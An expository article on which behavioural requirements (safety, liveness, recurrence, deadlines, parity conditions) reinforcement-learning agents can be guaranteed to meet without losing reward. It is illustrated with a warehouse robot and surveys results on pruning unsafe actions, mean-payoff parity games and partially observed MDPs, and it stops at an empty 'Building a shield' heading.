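# Which behavioural requirements a learning agent can be guaranteed to meet without losing optimality

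## Requirements, guarantees and optimality

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to earn a large total reward. A designer chooses the reward, a number the agent receives after each action. Some requirements are hard to express as such a number. A warehouse operator may want a robot that never drives into the stairwell, but no particular penalty means "never". Since the 1970s, computer scientists have developed exact ways to state such requirements and methods for proving that a program meets them, but those methods mostly assumed a full description of the program and its surroundings. A learning agent has no such description and discovers what its actions do by taking them. Whether anyone can still prove that it will behave as required, and how much reward it gives up if so, depends a good deal on the kind of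 requirement.

### A small warehouse

The usual model of an agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, a probability for every possible next state. For example, a warehouse robot might move between four places: a packing desk, a corridor, an inspection point and a stairwell. At the desk it can pack, which earns a reward of 1 and leaves it where it is, or step into the corridor. From the corridor it can walk to the inspection point or back to the desk. Only packing earns a reward, so going from the desk to the inspection point and back takes four unrewarded steps. In the corridor the robot can also hurry towards the inspection point. Hurrying takes one step, as walking does, but occasionally the robot skids through an open door into the stairwell, which it cannot leave. Its owner wants it to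 visit the inspection point and never enter the stairwell.

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its next action. It may use randomness, and it may depend on everything that has happened so far. The robot needs randomness or memory to do both its jobs, because a policy that uses only the current place and no randomness will either pack forever or leave the desk every time the robot gets there. The robot can instead pack for 96 steps, make the trip and start again, or it can leave the desk with probability 1/100 at each step. Either way it earns about 0.96 per step. A run is one infinite sequence of states and actions.

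Over an infinite run the plain sum of rewards is usually infinite, so researchers use one of two substitutes. The discounted reward is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, packing forever is worth 10, and an inspection trip at the start reduces that to 6.56. The mean payoff is the long-run average, (r₁ + … + r_N)/N as N grows without bound (or the lower limit, if the average never settles). Packing forever has mean payoff 1, and so does packing forever after one inspection trip or a thousand. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* that discounting is rather poorly suited to tasks that never restart, because it favours the near future, and pushing γ towards 1 to compensate makes learning slow and unstable. Mean payoff has the opposite fault, because it is unaffected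 by anything that happens only finitely often, even a decade of idleness.

### Safety and liveness

A requirement is a set of runs. The runs in the set are acceptable and the others are not, and that is all there is to it: "never enter the stairwell" is the set of runs in which the stairwell does not occur. (Papers also use the words property, specification and objective.)

The first useful division of these sets came from the study of programs that run at the same time. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) separated safety properties (something will not happen) from liveness properties (something must happen). Lamport's example of a safety property was that a program never stops with a wrong answer, and the matching liveness property was that it eventually stops. Lamport recalled in a later note on the paper that the terms came from Petri nets, a diagram notation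 for concurrent systems, where they have a different formal meaning.

Exact definitions came eight years later, in Alpern and Schneider's *Defining Liveness* (1985). A requirement is a safety requirement if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. It is a liveness requirement if every finite beginning has some continuation that makes the whole run acceptable. The stairwell rule is a safety requirement because the robot breaks it at an identifiable step, and nothing it does later helps. "Visit the inspection point at some time" is a liveness requirement. A robot that has packed for ten years without an inspection has not broken it, since it might still go tomorrow.

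The definition of liveness covers all sequences of states, including those that are physically impossible in the warehouse. A robot at the bottom of the stairs will never inspect anything, so a trap like this can make a liveness requirement impossible to meet after a finite stretch of behaviour, even though by definition no finite stretch can violate such a requirement.

Lamport noted that safety and liveness need different proofs. To prove safety, one finds a condition that holds at the start and checks that every step preserves it. For the robot, the condition is that it is at the desk, in the corridor or at the inspection point, and no walking or packing step takes it anywhere else. To prove liveness, one needs a quantity that keeps decreasing until the required event happens, such as the number of steps left to the inspection point. The difference also affects enforcement. A shield, a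 program that blocks or replaces dangerous actions, can keep the robot out of the stairwell by preventing it from hurrying, but it has no corresponding action to block when the robot never does something it is required to do.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every requirement is the intersection of a safety requirement and a liveness requirement. For example, "Reach the inspection point without entering the stairwell first" combines the safety requirement "Do not enter the stairwell before reaching the inspection point" with the liveness requirement "Eventually reach the inspection point". Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, give a general proof that needs no topology. For any requirement P, let S be the set of runs whose finite beginnings can all be continued into a run in P. S is a safety requirement because every run outside it has a finite beginning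 that cannot be continued into P. Let L contain every run in P and every run outside S. L is a liveness requirement because every finite beginning can be continued into a run in L. If a beginning has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L, and if it has none, all its continuations are outside S and so in L. The intersection of S and L is P, because both contain P and the only other runs in L are outside S.

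*Defining Liveness* also proves a less well-known theorem that, when there are at least two states, every requirement is the intersection of two *liveness* requirements. Take "never enter the stairwell, or else end up at the desk forever" and "never enter the stairwell, or else end up at the inspection point forever". Any finite beginning can be continued to satisfy each requirement separately, but together they are equivalent to "never enter the stairwell". So a proof that an agent can meet each of several liveness requirements is no evidence that it can meet them all together. The intersection of two safety requirements, however, is always another safety requirement.

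### The finer classes

Safety and liveness are too coarse for most of what follows, since "inspect once" and "inspect again and again" are both liveness requirements but demand very different amounts of effort from the robot. Manna and Pnueli classified requirements by how often a good thing has to occur, where a good thing is anything one can recognise after finitely many steps. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses the same hierarchy but adds a class at the bottom, the finitary requirements. These are the only requirements that an agent can learn with a certain standard guarantee in every environment. The formulas below are in linear temporal logic (LTL), where X means "at the next step", F "at some time" and G "always".

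| Class | What has to happen | For the robot | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitary | The first H steps settle the matter, for some fixed H | Inspect within ten steps | inspect ∨ X inspect ∨ … (up to ten X's) |
| Safety | The good thing holds at every point | Never enter the stairwell | G ¬stairwell |
| Guarantee | It occurs at least once | Inspect at some time | F inspect |
| Obligation | A combination of safety and guarantee | Never enter the stairwell, and inspect at some time | G ¬stairwell ∧ F inspect |
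| Recurrence | It occurs infinitely often | Keep coming back to inspect | G F inspect |
| Persistence | It holds at every point from some step on | End up at the inspection point for good | F G inspect |
| Reactivity | A combination of recurrence and persistence | If a call lamp lights infinitely often, inspect infinitely often | G F lamp → G F inspect |

One class of requirements is called "guarantee", which can be confusing in a subject about guarantees. The more common name for this class is reachability. Recurrence requirements are also called Büchi conditions.

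Finitary requirements are exactly those that are both safety and reachability requirements. The safety and reachability classes are each contained in both recurrence and persistence, so a method that handles every recurrence requirement also handles the stairwell rule. This hierarchy does not follow the division between safety and liveness. Manna and Pnueli show that a requirement from any class other than safety is the intersection of a safety requirement and a liveness requirement of that same class.

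Fairness here concerns which opportunities the robot must not ignore. It comes in two strengths, which belong to different rows of the table. Suppose the inspection point has a gate. Weak fairness, a recurrence requirement, forbids the robot to ignore a gate that stays open from some time on. Strong fairness, a reactivity requirement, forbids it to ignore a gate that opens infinitely often, even if the gate keeps closing in between. Neither limits the delay, so the robot may disregard the first million openings.

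Engineers mostly use the safety class of the ladder, judging by 55 specification patterns that Dwyer and colleagues published in 1998. The documentation of Spot, a software library for temporal logic and automata, sorts each pattern into its narrowest class and lists 37 safety patterns, 12 recurrence, two obligation, two reactivity, and one each of guarantee and persistence. But safety requirements alone are not enough, because a system that does nothing can satisfy them. In Manna and Pnueli's classic example, a system obeys the rule that two processes must never be in their critical section together if neither process ever enters it. Likewise, a robot with its battery removed obeys a rule never to enter the stairwell.

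All the table's examples are omega-regular, meaning that a finite automaton reading the run can check them. A common way to write any omega-regular requirement is as a parity condition, which assigns each state a whole number and accepts a run if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even. If the inspection point is numbered 0 and every other state 1, the condition accepts exactly the runs that inspect infinitely often. It therefore rejects any run that enters the stairwell, because every later state is numbered 1, so in this warehouse one parity condition covers both of the owner's wishes.

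### How strong a guarantee is

The robot that leaves its desk with probability 1/100 at each step will inspect infinitely often with probability one, or *almost surely*. It does not do so *surely*, meaning on every possible run, because it could happen to pack at every step. The robot with the counter does inspect infinitely often on every possible run. Sometimes the randomness is in the environment and no counter will help. *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* (Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin, 2018) gives a small MDP in which no policy meets the requirement surely, although repeating one action forever meets it almost surely.

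The distinction disappears for safety requirements. A violation is evident after finitely many steps, and in a finite MDP any finite sequence of steps that can happen has positive probability. A policy that can violate a safety requirement therefore does so with positive probability.

A guarantee *with high probability* is weaker than both. The standard form is the PAC guarantee ("probably approximately correct"). In the version of Yang and colleagues, the user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm samples N transitions and outputs a policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the value of that policy is within ε of the best possible. The algorithm counts as efficient only if N grows at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. When the value is itself the probability of meeting a requirement, ε adds a second chance of failure. For the stairwell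 rule with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the learner may return a bad policy up to one time in twenty, and the rest of the time it may return one that ends in the stairwell on one run in a hundred.

Some guarantees hold only in the limit. The learner produces a sequence of policies whose values converge to the optimal value with probability one, but nobody can tell when they are close. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for reachability requirements: from some finite stage on, every policy is exactly optimal. But that stage depends on features of the MDP that the learner does not know, so the learner can reach it without anyone knowing.

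A PAC guarantee applies to the policy the agent has at the end of learning, not to its behaviour while it learns. Yang and colleagues let the agent reset to its starting state while it samples, so a robot that skids into a stairwell a hundred times in training, and is carried back each time, can still satisfy their definition. Křetínský and colleagues set a harder task, in which the agent learns during a single run and the requirement applies to the whole run, including early mistakes. The first kind of guarantee may be enough for an agent that learns in simulation, but it plainly isn't enough for one that learns on a warehouse floor.

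### What the agent knows beforehand

Křetínský and colleagues give their agent the *transition graph*, which shows which next states are possible after each action but not how likely they are. This is less than a full model, but still a lot of information. The graph shows that hurrying can lead to the stairwell, so the robot can avoid hurrying without ever trying it. More generally, Palasamudram and colleagues point out that the graph alone determines the states from which a policy can meet an omega-regular requirement almost surely. If hurrying were the only way to the inspection point, no policy could inspect almost surely, whether the robot skids one time in ten or one time in a billion.

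The second common piece of prior knowledge is p_min, a lower bound on every nonzero transition probability. It lets an agent infer that an outcome is impossible after enough tries without seeing it. An outcome with probability p fails to occur in N tries with probability (1 − p)^N. With p_min = 0.01, a robot that has hurried 459 times without a skid can conclude that skidding is impossible, and a robot that can skid will wrongly reach this conclusion less than 1% of the time. Without the bound, no number of trips without a skid is enough to rule skidding out. Those trips also take the robot past an open stairwell door 459 times, so for this hazard it would be much better to know the graph. Křetínský and colleagues call the bound realistic in many scenarios, whereas Palasamudram and colleagues list it among the parameters that are typically unknown. The second view seems more accurate for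 anything other than a well-measured machine, because p_min depends on the rarest event in the environment, which has the fewest observations.

An *end component* is a set of states and actions within which the agent can stay forever and get from every state to every other. The desk, the corridor and the inspection point form one, with packing and walking as the actions. The stairwell forms another by itself. Hurrying belongs to neither, because it can take the robot out of the first with no way back. Under any policy, the states and actions that a run repeats forever form an end component with probability one. Mean payoff and recurrence depend only on long-run behaviour, so they are determined by which end component the agent settles in and how it divides its time there. Many theorems assume that the MDP is communicating, which means that it forms a single end component. This assumption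 is stronger than it may look, because it implies that the agent can recover from any mistake.

### Optimal compared with what

Suppose the owner tightens the inspection rule to one visit in every 100 steps. This is now a safety requirement, because a missed deadline can be detected immediately. The robot does best by packing for 96 steps and spending four on the detour, for a mean payoff of 0.96. This is the *constrained optimum*, the best reward among policies that meet the requirement. The *unconstrained optimum*, the best among all policies, is 1. A learner that reaches 0.96 therefore achieves the constrained optimum but falls 4% short of the unconstrained one.

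The gap between the unconstrained and constrained optima can be anything from zero to the whole payoff. If the robot only has to inspect at some time, both optima are 1, because a single detour doesn't change the mean payoff. If it has to end up at the inspection point for good, the constrained optimum is 0, so a robot that earns nothing in the long run is constrained-optimal. A proof that an agent meets its requirement "without sacrificing optimality" may therefore show that the requirement doesn't lower the optimal payoff, or only that learning adds no loss beyond what the requirement already causes. Under discounting, there may also be no best policy. A robot that must inspect once loses less the longer it delays the trip, so policies can come as close as one likes to the constrained optimum of 10, but none reaches it.

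Kazemi and colleagues describe two problems that an agent with a requirement might have to solve. The first is to find a policy that maximises the probability of meeting the requirement, regardless of reward. The PAC results of Yang and colleagues concern this problem. The second is to maximise average reward among the policies that solve the first. The requirement takes strict priority, so a policy that meets it with probability 1 and earns no reward is better than one that meets it with probability 0.999 and earns a reward of 1 at every step.

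Křetínský and colleagues impose the requirement, surely or almost surely, and then maximise reward subject to it. If some policy can meet the requirement almost surely, the almost-sure version selects the same policies as the strict ordering. If none can, as when the robot can reach the inspection point only by hurrying, imposing the requirement leaves the robot with no permissible policy. Maximising the probability of meeting the requirement still yields a policy, in which the robot hurries and succeeds with probability 1 − p. When the MDP is fully known, including its probabilities, this maximisation involves no learning. Graph algorithms find the end components, and linear programming completes the maximisation.

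## The cost of a requirement in a known environment, from 1985

If the warehouse robot's owner knows everything about the building, including how often a hurrying robot skids, the robot has nothing to learn. The remaining question is how much packing the robot must give up to meet a requirement. Safety and liveness differ even in this case, because under Alpern and Schneider's 1985 definitions, only a safety violation can always be detected after finitely many steps.

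### Striking out unsafe actions

Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002), in *Permissive strategies*, give a short procedure for safety requirements in games where a controller faces an opponent who makes some of the moves. In an MDP, chance replaces the opponent. The procedure starts with the set W of all states that are not bad in themselves, here every place except the stairwell. It removes each action that could lead outside W, then removes from W each state that has no action left, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

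In the warehouse, the procedure removes hurrying and stops, since the robot can still walk. If the corridor also had a ledge beside it where every movement risked a fall down the stairs, the first pass would remove hurrying and every action on the ledge, so the ledge would no longer be in W. The second pass would then remove stepping onto the ledge. The procedure always ends because every pass that changes W removes at least one state from it.

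From any state outside W, the robot can end up in a bad state by chance, whatever it does, so a safe policy never leaves W. A policy that uses only the remaining actions cannot leave W. The remaining actions are therefore the largest safe set, meaning they permit every safe policy and no unsafe one.

Pruning requires only the transition graph, not the transition probabilities, and leaves an ordinary MDP with fewer states and actions. The optimum of this smaller MDP is the constrained optimum. Almagor, Kupferman and Velner (2016), in *Minimizing Expected Cost Under Hard Boolean Constraints, with Applications to Quantitative Synthesis*, recall that every mean-payoff MDP has an optimal memoryless policy, which an algorithm can find in polynomial time. This also holds for the pruned MDP, so the owner can prune for safety first and then optimise reward.

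The reward lost to a requirement depends on what the agent could have reached through the forbidden actions. In the warehouse the loss is zero, because the stairwell gives no reward and the robot gets the most by staying at its desk. If the bottom of the stairs gave a reward of 2 per step, the unconstrained optimum would be 2 per step, and the stairwell rule would halve it to 1.

### No largest set for liveness

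The owner cannot write a similar list of permitted actions for "keep coming back to inspect" that allows all acceptable behaviour and nothing else. The robot may pack once before it sets off, or twice, or a million times. A list that permits all of these must always permit one more packing step, so it also permits packing forever, which is not acceptable. A limit on the number of packing steps would fix this, but every limit excludes some acceptable behaviour, and a higher limit would also work.

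Bernet and colleagues prove this in general. Suppose the robot can break its requirement along some endless path P without ever leaving W, the states from which it could still succeed. For each finite beginning of P, some acceptable policy follows it and then does whatever is needed to meet the requirement. A largest set of permitted behaviours would include all these policies, so it would also include every finite beginning of P and therefore P itself, which breaks the requirement. So a largest set exists only where staying inside W is enough to meet the requirement, in which case the requirement amounts to a safety requirement. They give this as one reason controller synthesis theory has concentrated on safety.

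Any rule that only lists permitted next actions, even if the list depends on the whole history, permits an endless run exactly when it permits all of that run's finite beginnings. The runs it permits therefore always form a safety requirement. Alur and Henzinger (1998) observe in *Finitary Fairness* that the set of all runs of any program is likewise a safety requirement.

Bernet and colleagues settle for a smaller set that permits at least everything a memoryless acceptable strategy would do. For a recurrence requirement, they use a counter that goes up with every step the robot spends away from the good state and returns to zero at each visit. The robot must not let the counter exceed the number of states that are not good. This is a safety requirement on pairs of a place and a count, so the pruning procedure can handle it. The warehouse has three places other than the inspection point,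 so the limit is three. A trip from the inspection point to the desk and back passes through the corridor, the desk and the corridor again, which uses all three steps and leaves no time to pack, so the robot's mean payoff is 0. With a limit of 399, the robot could pack for 396 steps per visit, so its payoff depends heavily on a number that the original requirement does not contain. Křetínský and colleagues similarly complain that reducing a parity requirement to a safety requirement can leave a learning agent arbitrarily far from the reward it could have earned.

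### Ever longer intervals

A robot that packs K times between four-step detours has a mean payoff of K/(K + 4). This is 0.99 with K = 396 and 0.999 with K = 3,996, but no fixed K gives 1. The robot can, however, increase K over time. If it packs once before the first detour, twice before the second, and so on, then after n detours it has packed n(n + 1)/2 times in n(n + 9)/2 steps. Its mean payoff is then (n + 1)/(n + 9), which tends to 1. This robot inspects infinitely often on every run without reducing its long-run mean payoff, so the constrained optimum equals the unconstrained one.

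The robot can meet the recurrence requirement without lowering its mean payoff only because its inspections become ever rarer. It could also double the interval each time, packing 2, 4, 8, 16 times and so on between inspections. It would then inspect 18 times in the first million steps and 38 times in the first trillion, while still meeting the requirement surely and having a mean payoff of 1. Neither the requirement nor the mean payoff favours the first schedule over this one. An owner who wanted inspections to catch faults would still have the guarantee, but the robot would soon make almost no inspections.

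Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdziński (2005), in *Mean-Payoff Parity Games*, were the first to study this combination in general. In their games the agent receives the mean payoff if the run meets a parity condition, and minus infinity if it doesn't. Their first example has no opponent and three states. The left and middle states pay 10, and the right state pays 2. From the middle state the agent can go left and back or right and back, and it must visit the right state infinitely often. Without memory or randomness it gets either minus infinity or 6. If it makes more and more trips to the left between trips to the right, it gets 10.

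No agent with finite memory averages 10 in this game. An agent with k memory states has only 3k combinations of memory and place, so it eventually repeats a cycle of at most 3k steps. At least one step of the cycle yields only 2, which caps the average at 10 − 8/(3k). (The paper prints a plus sign there, evidently by mistake.) Chatterjee and colleagues prove that every such game has an optimal strategy, even against an opponent. This strategy can always alternate between maximising payoff for a long stretch and making a finite excursion to satisfy the parity condition, with each stretch longer than the last. *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives* (2009) adds that if some strategy with finite memory is optimal, then so is some strategy with none.

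A running balance shows where finite memory fails. The robot starts with some credit, and each step adds the reward and subtracts a fixed target average. In an *energy parity game*, the agent must satisfy the parity condition without ever letting this balance fall below zero. With a target of 0.99, each packing step adds 0.01 and each detour subtracts 3.96, so 396 packing steps make up for one detour. With a target of 1, packing adds nothing and each detour subtracts 4, so any starting credit runs out after finitely many detours. The balance of the robot with growing intervals also falls without limit, but after n detours it has fallen by only 4n over roughly n²/2 steps, so the average shortfall per step tends to zero.

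*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) proves that a finite-memory agent can reach a target average exactly when some finite credit is enough. If any cycle of the agent's memory and place together lost credit, an opponent could make the agent repeat it forever and pull the average below the target. *Energy Parity Games* (2010) proves that energy parity games and mean-payoff parity games are equivalent up to a polynomial change in size. It follows that deciding who wins a mean-payoff parity game is in NP ∩ coNP, the class of problems where yes and no answers both have proofs that a computer can check quickly.

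The owner of this warehouse gains little from infinite memory, since it only closes the gap between 0.999 and 1. Randomness can even replace memory, as with the robot that leaves its desk with a fixed probability at each step. *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games* (Dantam and Mayr, 2026) shows that an agent in an MDP needs no memory to do as well as possible at satisfying a parity condition while keeping its average payoff *strictly above* a threshold, provided it may randomise. Without randomisation, it may need exponentially many memory states. If the average must instead be *at least* the threshold, the agent may need infinite memory even when neither chance nor an opponent is involved.

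### Surely met, cheap on average

An owner may want a requirement to hold on every possible run but want the cost to be low only on average. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2013), in *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*, call the search for policies that do both beyond-worst-case synthesis. They treat the environment as an opponent when checking the requirement and as random when calculating the average cost. The requirement must hold even against moves to which their stochastic model gives probability zero. So if the model is wrong about which moves in the graph are likely, or even possible, the average cost can be higher than expected, but the requirement still holds.

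Their example is a commuter who must reach work within 60 minutes. The car takes 33 minutes on average, but heavy traffic can push it past the hour, so the requirement rules it out. The bicycle takes 45 minutes. The commuter does better by trying the train and going home for the bicycle after three delays in a row. This plan takes about 37.45 minutes on average and never more than 58. The requirement adds about four and a half minutes to the average trip, and the commuter has to keep count of the delays. If the state includes the elapsed time, the 60-minute limit is a safety requirement like the stairwell rule. Bruyère and colleagues find that when the hard requirement instead concerns a mean payoff, infinite memory can achieve strictly more than finite memory.

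The gap becomes drastic when the hard requirement is one of liveness. Almagor and colleagues give an MDP in which the agent can wait at a cost of 1 per step but has to visit a good state infinitely often on every possible run. It can take a repeatable gamble that reaches the good state half the time, or an option that always works but costs 10 per step from then on.

Gambling alone does not meet the requirement, because on some possible run the gamble fails every time, so the agent must be prepared to give up at some stage and take the expensive way. An agent with finite memory can tolerate only a bounded number of failures in a row. A losing streak of that length has a fixed positive probability, so over an endless run it happens with probability one, and the agent's expected cost is 10. An agent with infinite memory can tolerate more failures each round. If it tolerates eleven in the first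 round, twelve in the second, and so on, and waits longer and longer between rounds, the chance that it ever gives up is below 1/1,024 and its expected cost is below 1.01. By tolerating more failures from the start, it can bring its expected cost as close to 1 as it likes. No policy reaches 1, and so none is optimal, since surely any policy that meets the requirement has a positive probability of giving up.

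If the owner asked only for the requirement to hold almost surely, the agent could repeat the gamble forever, more and more rarely, at a cost of exactly 1. In this example, requiring the agent to meet the requirement even in a run of endless bad luck, which has probability zero, multiplies a finite-memory agent's cost by nearly ten. It's hard to see why an owner would want that unless they distrusted the stated probabilities. The distinction matters less for computation. Almagor and colleagues show that finding the limiting cost is in NP ∩ coNP for both finite and infinite memory.

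### Deadlines

The inspections stop becoming rarer if the owner sets a deadline. With at most d steps from one inspection to the next, the robot can pack d − 4 times per round and earns an average of 1 − 4/d per step. A deadline of 8 steps halves the packing, and one of 400 steps reduces it by 1%. The owner can choose the deadline, but has to give up some reward to get regular inspections.

A deadline is a safety requirement, so pruning works again. The owner pairs each place with the number of steps left until the next inspection is due, which turns three places and a deadline of 100 into about 300 states. The inspection point is two steps from the desk, so the procedure removes the state "at the desk with one step left" and the action that leads to it, packing with two steps left. Leaving is then the only permitted action at the desk with two steps left, so the shield makes the robot go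 and inspect even though it can only block actions.

Alur and Henzinger examined what they call finitary fairness, which requires a bound on postponement to exist but doesn't specify it. For each k, "never postpone anything more than k times in a row" is a safety requirement. The combined requirement, "for some k, never postpone anything more than k times in a row", is a liveness requirement, since any finite delay is compatible with a large enough k, and no finite automaton can check it. It excludes the robot with growing intervals. The behaviours that remain can approach a mean payoff of 1 but cannot reach it, because each bound k lowers the payoff by 4/k.

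Alur and Henzinger defend the stronger requirement by pointing out that every real scheduler without randomness has finite memory. If such a scheduler has k states and postpones something for k + 1 steps, it has repeated a state, so it could go round the same loop and postpone forever. A finite-memory scheduler that is fair on every run therefore has a limit on how long it can postpone anything. Likewise, if a robot controlled by an ordinary program surely inspects again and again, it does so within some deadline, though the deadline may be extremely long.

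This link does not hold when choices are random. As Alur and Henzinger mention in a footnote, a scheduler that tosses a coin at each step is fair with probability one and bounded with probability zero. The robot that leaves its desk with probability 1/100 behaves the same way. About one in 23,000 of its stays at the desk includes a thousand packing steps or more, and over an infinite run the robot almost surely exceeds every fixed deadline.

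Chance in the environment can make a deadline impossible to guarantee, even at a lower mean payoff. Suppose the inspection point has a gate that opens half the time when the robot tries it. The robot can still, almost surely, inspect infinitely often without lowering its mean payoff. But the gate can stay shut for any number of tries in a row, and eventually will, so no policy can be sure of meeting any deadline, and the pruning procedure would remove every state.

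Leaving time out of a requirement has two advantages, according to Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn's *Finitary Winning in ω-Regular Games* (2009). The requirement is simpler, and it doesn't depend on how finely the model divides time. If an engineer splits each of the robot's steps into ten motor commands, a 100-step deadline has to become a 1,000-step deadline, while "infinitely often" can stay as it is. But a bound can make the mathematics easier. Their *Stochastic Games with Finitary Objectives* (2009) gives a polynomial-time method for finding the states from which a player can win a bounded parity game with probability one. Nobody then had such a method for the unbounded version.

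*Strategy templates* are a compromise between a list of permitted actions and a fixed deadline. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) uses templates that specify actions the agent must never take, actions it must eventually stop taking, and groups of actions it must not neglect. If the agent is infinitely often able to use such a group, it must do so infinitely often. For the robot, "leave the desk" would be one such group. No list of permitted next actions can express the second and third kinds of rule.

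To enforce the template, a program counts the robot's steps at the desk since it last left, multiplies the count by a parameter γ, and adds the result to the weight of leaving. With γ = 0.01, after 100 steps at the desk, a robot that would otherwise almost never leave has about an even chance of leaving at the next step. The program also deletes any action whose probability falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 5%, it deletes packing after about 1,900 steps, so this method also imposes a deadline, though a very loose one that the owner sets indirectly. Anand and colleagues report that the method can approach the optimal reward when the agent can get from any state where success is still possible to any other such state.

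### When the best-paid region is out of bounds

The recurrence requirement did not reduce the robot's long-run average reward in the warehouse because the robot could always return to its desk. Suppose the inspection point moves to an annexe behind a one-way door, and the annexe has its own desk, where packing gives a reward of 0.6. The robot must then choose between two end components. If it stays in the main building, it receives 1 per step and never inspects. If it goes through the door, it can inspect infinitely often, at ever longer intervals as before, and average 0.6. The constrained optimum is therefore 0.6. Requiring even a single inspection lowers the optimum by 0.4, whereas in the original building it had no effect.

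A requirement can also rule out the place with the highest reward when no door is involved. Suppose the main building has a front desk with a reward of 1 and a back desk with a reward of 0.8, and the owner wants the robot to eventually stop using the front desk for good. The parity condition for this gives the front desk the number 1 and every other place the number 2. Using the front desk only rarely doesn't help, because even once every billion steps is still infinitely often. The most the robot can get in the long run is therefore 0.8 per step.

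Křetínský and colleagues call an end component *good* if the smallest number in it is even, and *weakly good* if it contains a good one. In a good end component, the robot can visit the smallest-numbered state more and more rarely, so the requirement doesn't reduce the best mean payoff available there. In a weakly good one, the robot may have to confine itself to a smaller part with a lower mean payoff. When the requirement has to hold almost surely and the MDP is known, any loss in mean payoff therefore comes entirely from the restriction on which end components the robot may settle in. An agent that has to learn the probabilities is under the same restriction and also makes estimation errors.

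### Hidden states

So far the robot has always known where it is. In a *partially observed* MDP (POMDP), the agent receives only an observation, which may be the same in several states, so its policy can depend only on the history of observations and actions. This only makes planning slower for some requirements, but for others no algorithm can decide in every case whether an acceptable policy exists.

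Baier, Bertrand and Größer (2008), in *On Decision Problems for Probabilistic Büchi Automata*, showed that recurrence and persistence differ in decidability. They prove that an algorithm can decide whether some policy in a POMDP visits a set of good states infinitely often with probability one. Their proof first changes the POMDP so that each step out of a good state leads, with probability one half, to a new final state. A run that would visit good states infinitely often in the original POMDP then almost surely reaches the final state, while a run that would visit them only finitely often may never reach it. This reduces the question to whether a policy can reach one state almost surely. The algorithm answers that by tracking the set of states the agent might be in, which gives an ordinary MDP of exponential size.

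They also prove that no algorithm can decide whether some policy achieves persistence with probability one, or recurrence with positive probability. One of the automata in the paper suggests why. In warehouse terms, the robot waits at a shut gate that opens with probability 1 − λ at each step, but it cannot see whether the gate has opened. If it drives while the gate is shut, it wrecks itself. If it gets through, the gate shuts behind it and the robot has to do the same again. If it waits k₁ steps before the first attempt, k₂ before the second, and so on, it survives forever with probability (1 − λ^k₁)(1 − λ^k₂)(1 − λ^k₃)…. For a schedule with two waits of one step, four of two steps, eight of three, and so on, this product is positive if λ is below 1/2 and zero otherwise. Whether the schedule gives the robot any chance of surviving forever therefore depends on λ as well as the transition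 graph. In a fully observed MDP, the graph alone would determine this.

This puzzle is easy on its own, since longer waits work for every λ. Baier and colleagues add a second condition, which the robot can meet only if its waits are short enough. Together, the two conditions can encode a problem about probabilistic automata that other researchers had already proved undecidable.

The encoding needs waits that grow without limit, which a robot with finite memory cannot carry out. In *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013) considered only finite-memory policies, because nobody can build any other kind. They found that an algorithm can then decide, for every parity requirement, whether some such policy meets it almost surely. The algorithm takes exponential time, and no algorithm can avoid that in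 general. The table shows the results for recurrence and persistence.

| Is there a policy that achieves … | With any memory | With finite memory |
|---|---|---|
| recurrence almost surely? | Decidable | Decidable |
| recurrence with positive probability? | Undecidable | Decidable |
| persistence almost surely? | Undecidable | Decidable |
| persistence with positive probability? | Decidable | Decidable |
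| either one with probability at least λ, for a given λ between 0 and 1? | Undecidable | Undecidable |

For persistence, a finite-memory agent may need to remember more than the set of places where it might be. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example in which a finite-memory policy succeeds almost surely but no policy based on that set alone does. *Revelations* (2024) instead starts from these sets and looks for a class of POMDPs in which parity requirements are decidable without a limit on memory.

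Restricting memory does not help with the last row of the table. The problem is harder when the owner accepts a 99% chance that the robot keeps inspecting than when the owner insists on probability one.

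## Safety filters for learning agents, from 2015

Pruning requires only the transition graph, so the warehouse owner can do it before anyone knows the reward for packing or how often a hurrying robot skids. An ordinary learning algorithm can then search for the best safe policy by trial and error without the risk of sending the robot into the stairwell.

In *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015) turned this idea into an algorithm. Their agent plays a deterministic game against its surroundings, and the designer knows the rules of the game but not the rewards. The algorithm first computes the largest safe set of actions. It then applies a form of Q-learning that assumes the surroundings always make the worst move for the agent. Q-learning keeps an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state and corrects it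 after every step. For requirements that restrict only the current state and the next one, such as the stairwell rule, they prove that the algorithm converges to a policy with the highest worst-case reward of all policies that meet the requirement.

The test used two robots that take turns moving on a grid. The learning robot must not collide with the other one. It earns a reward of 1 whenever the two are diagonal neighbours, but it has to discover this rule for itself. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that needs k steps to get into position can earn at most 0.9^k/(1 − 0.9), which is 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29 for k from 0 to 3. On a 4×4 grid the learned values converged to these maximums, so the policy was optimal. On a 10×10 grid, pruning took 300 seconds and learning took 772 seconds.

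When Wen and colleagues also required the robot to keep returning to one of two corners, there was no longer a largest set of permitted behaviours, and the reward depended on which smaller set they used. On a 3×3 grid, a set without memory gave a reward of 5.74. A counter that forced regular visits gave 8.09 with a limit of 4 and 9.86 with a limit of 20. Learning took 10 seconds with the lower limit and 276 seconds with the higher one.

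### Building a shield

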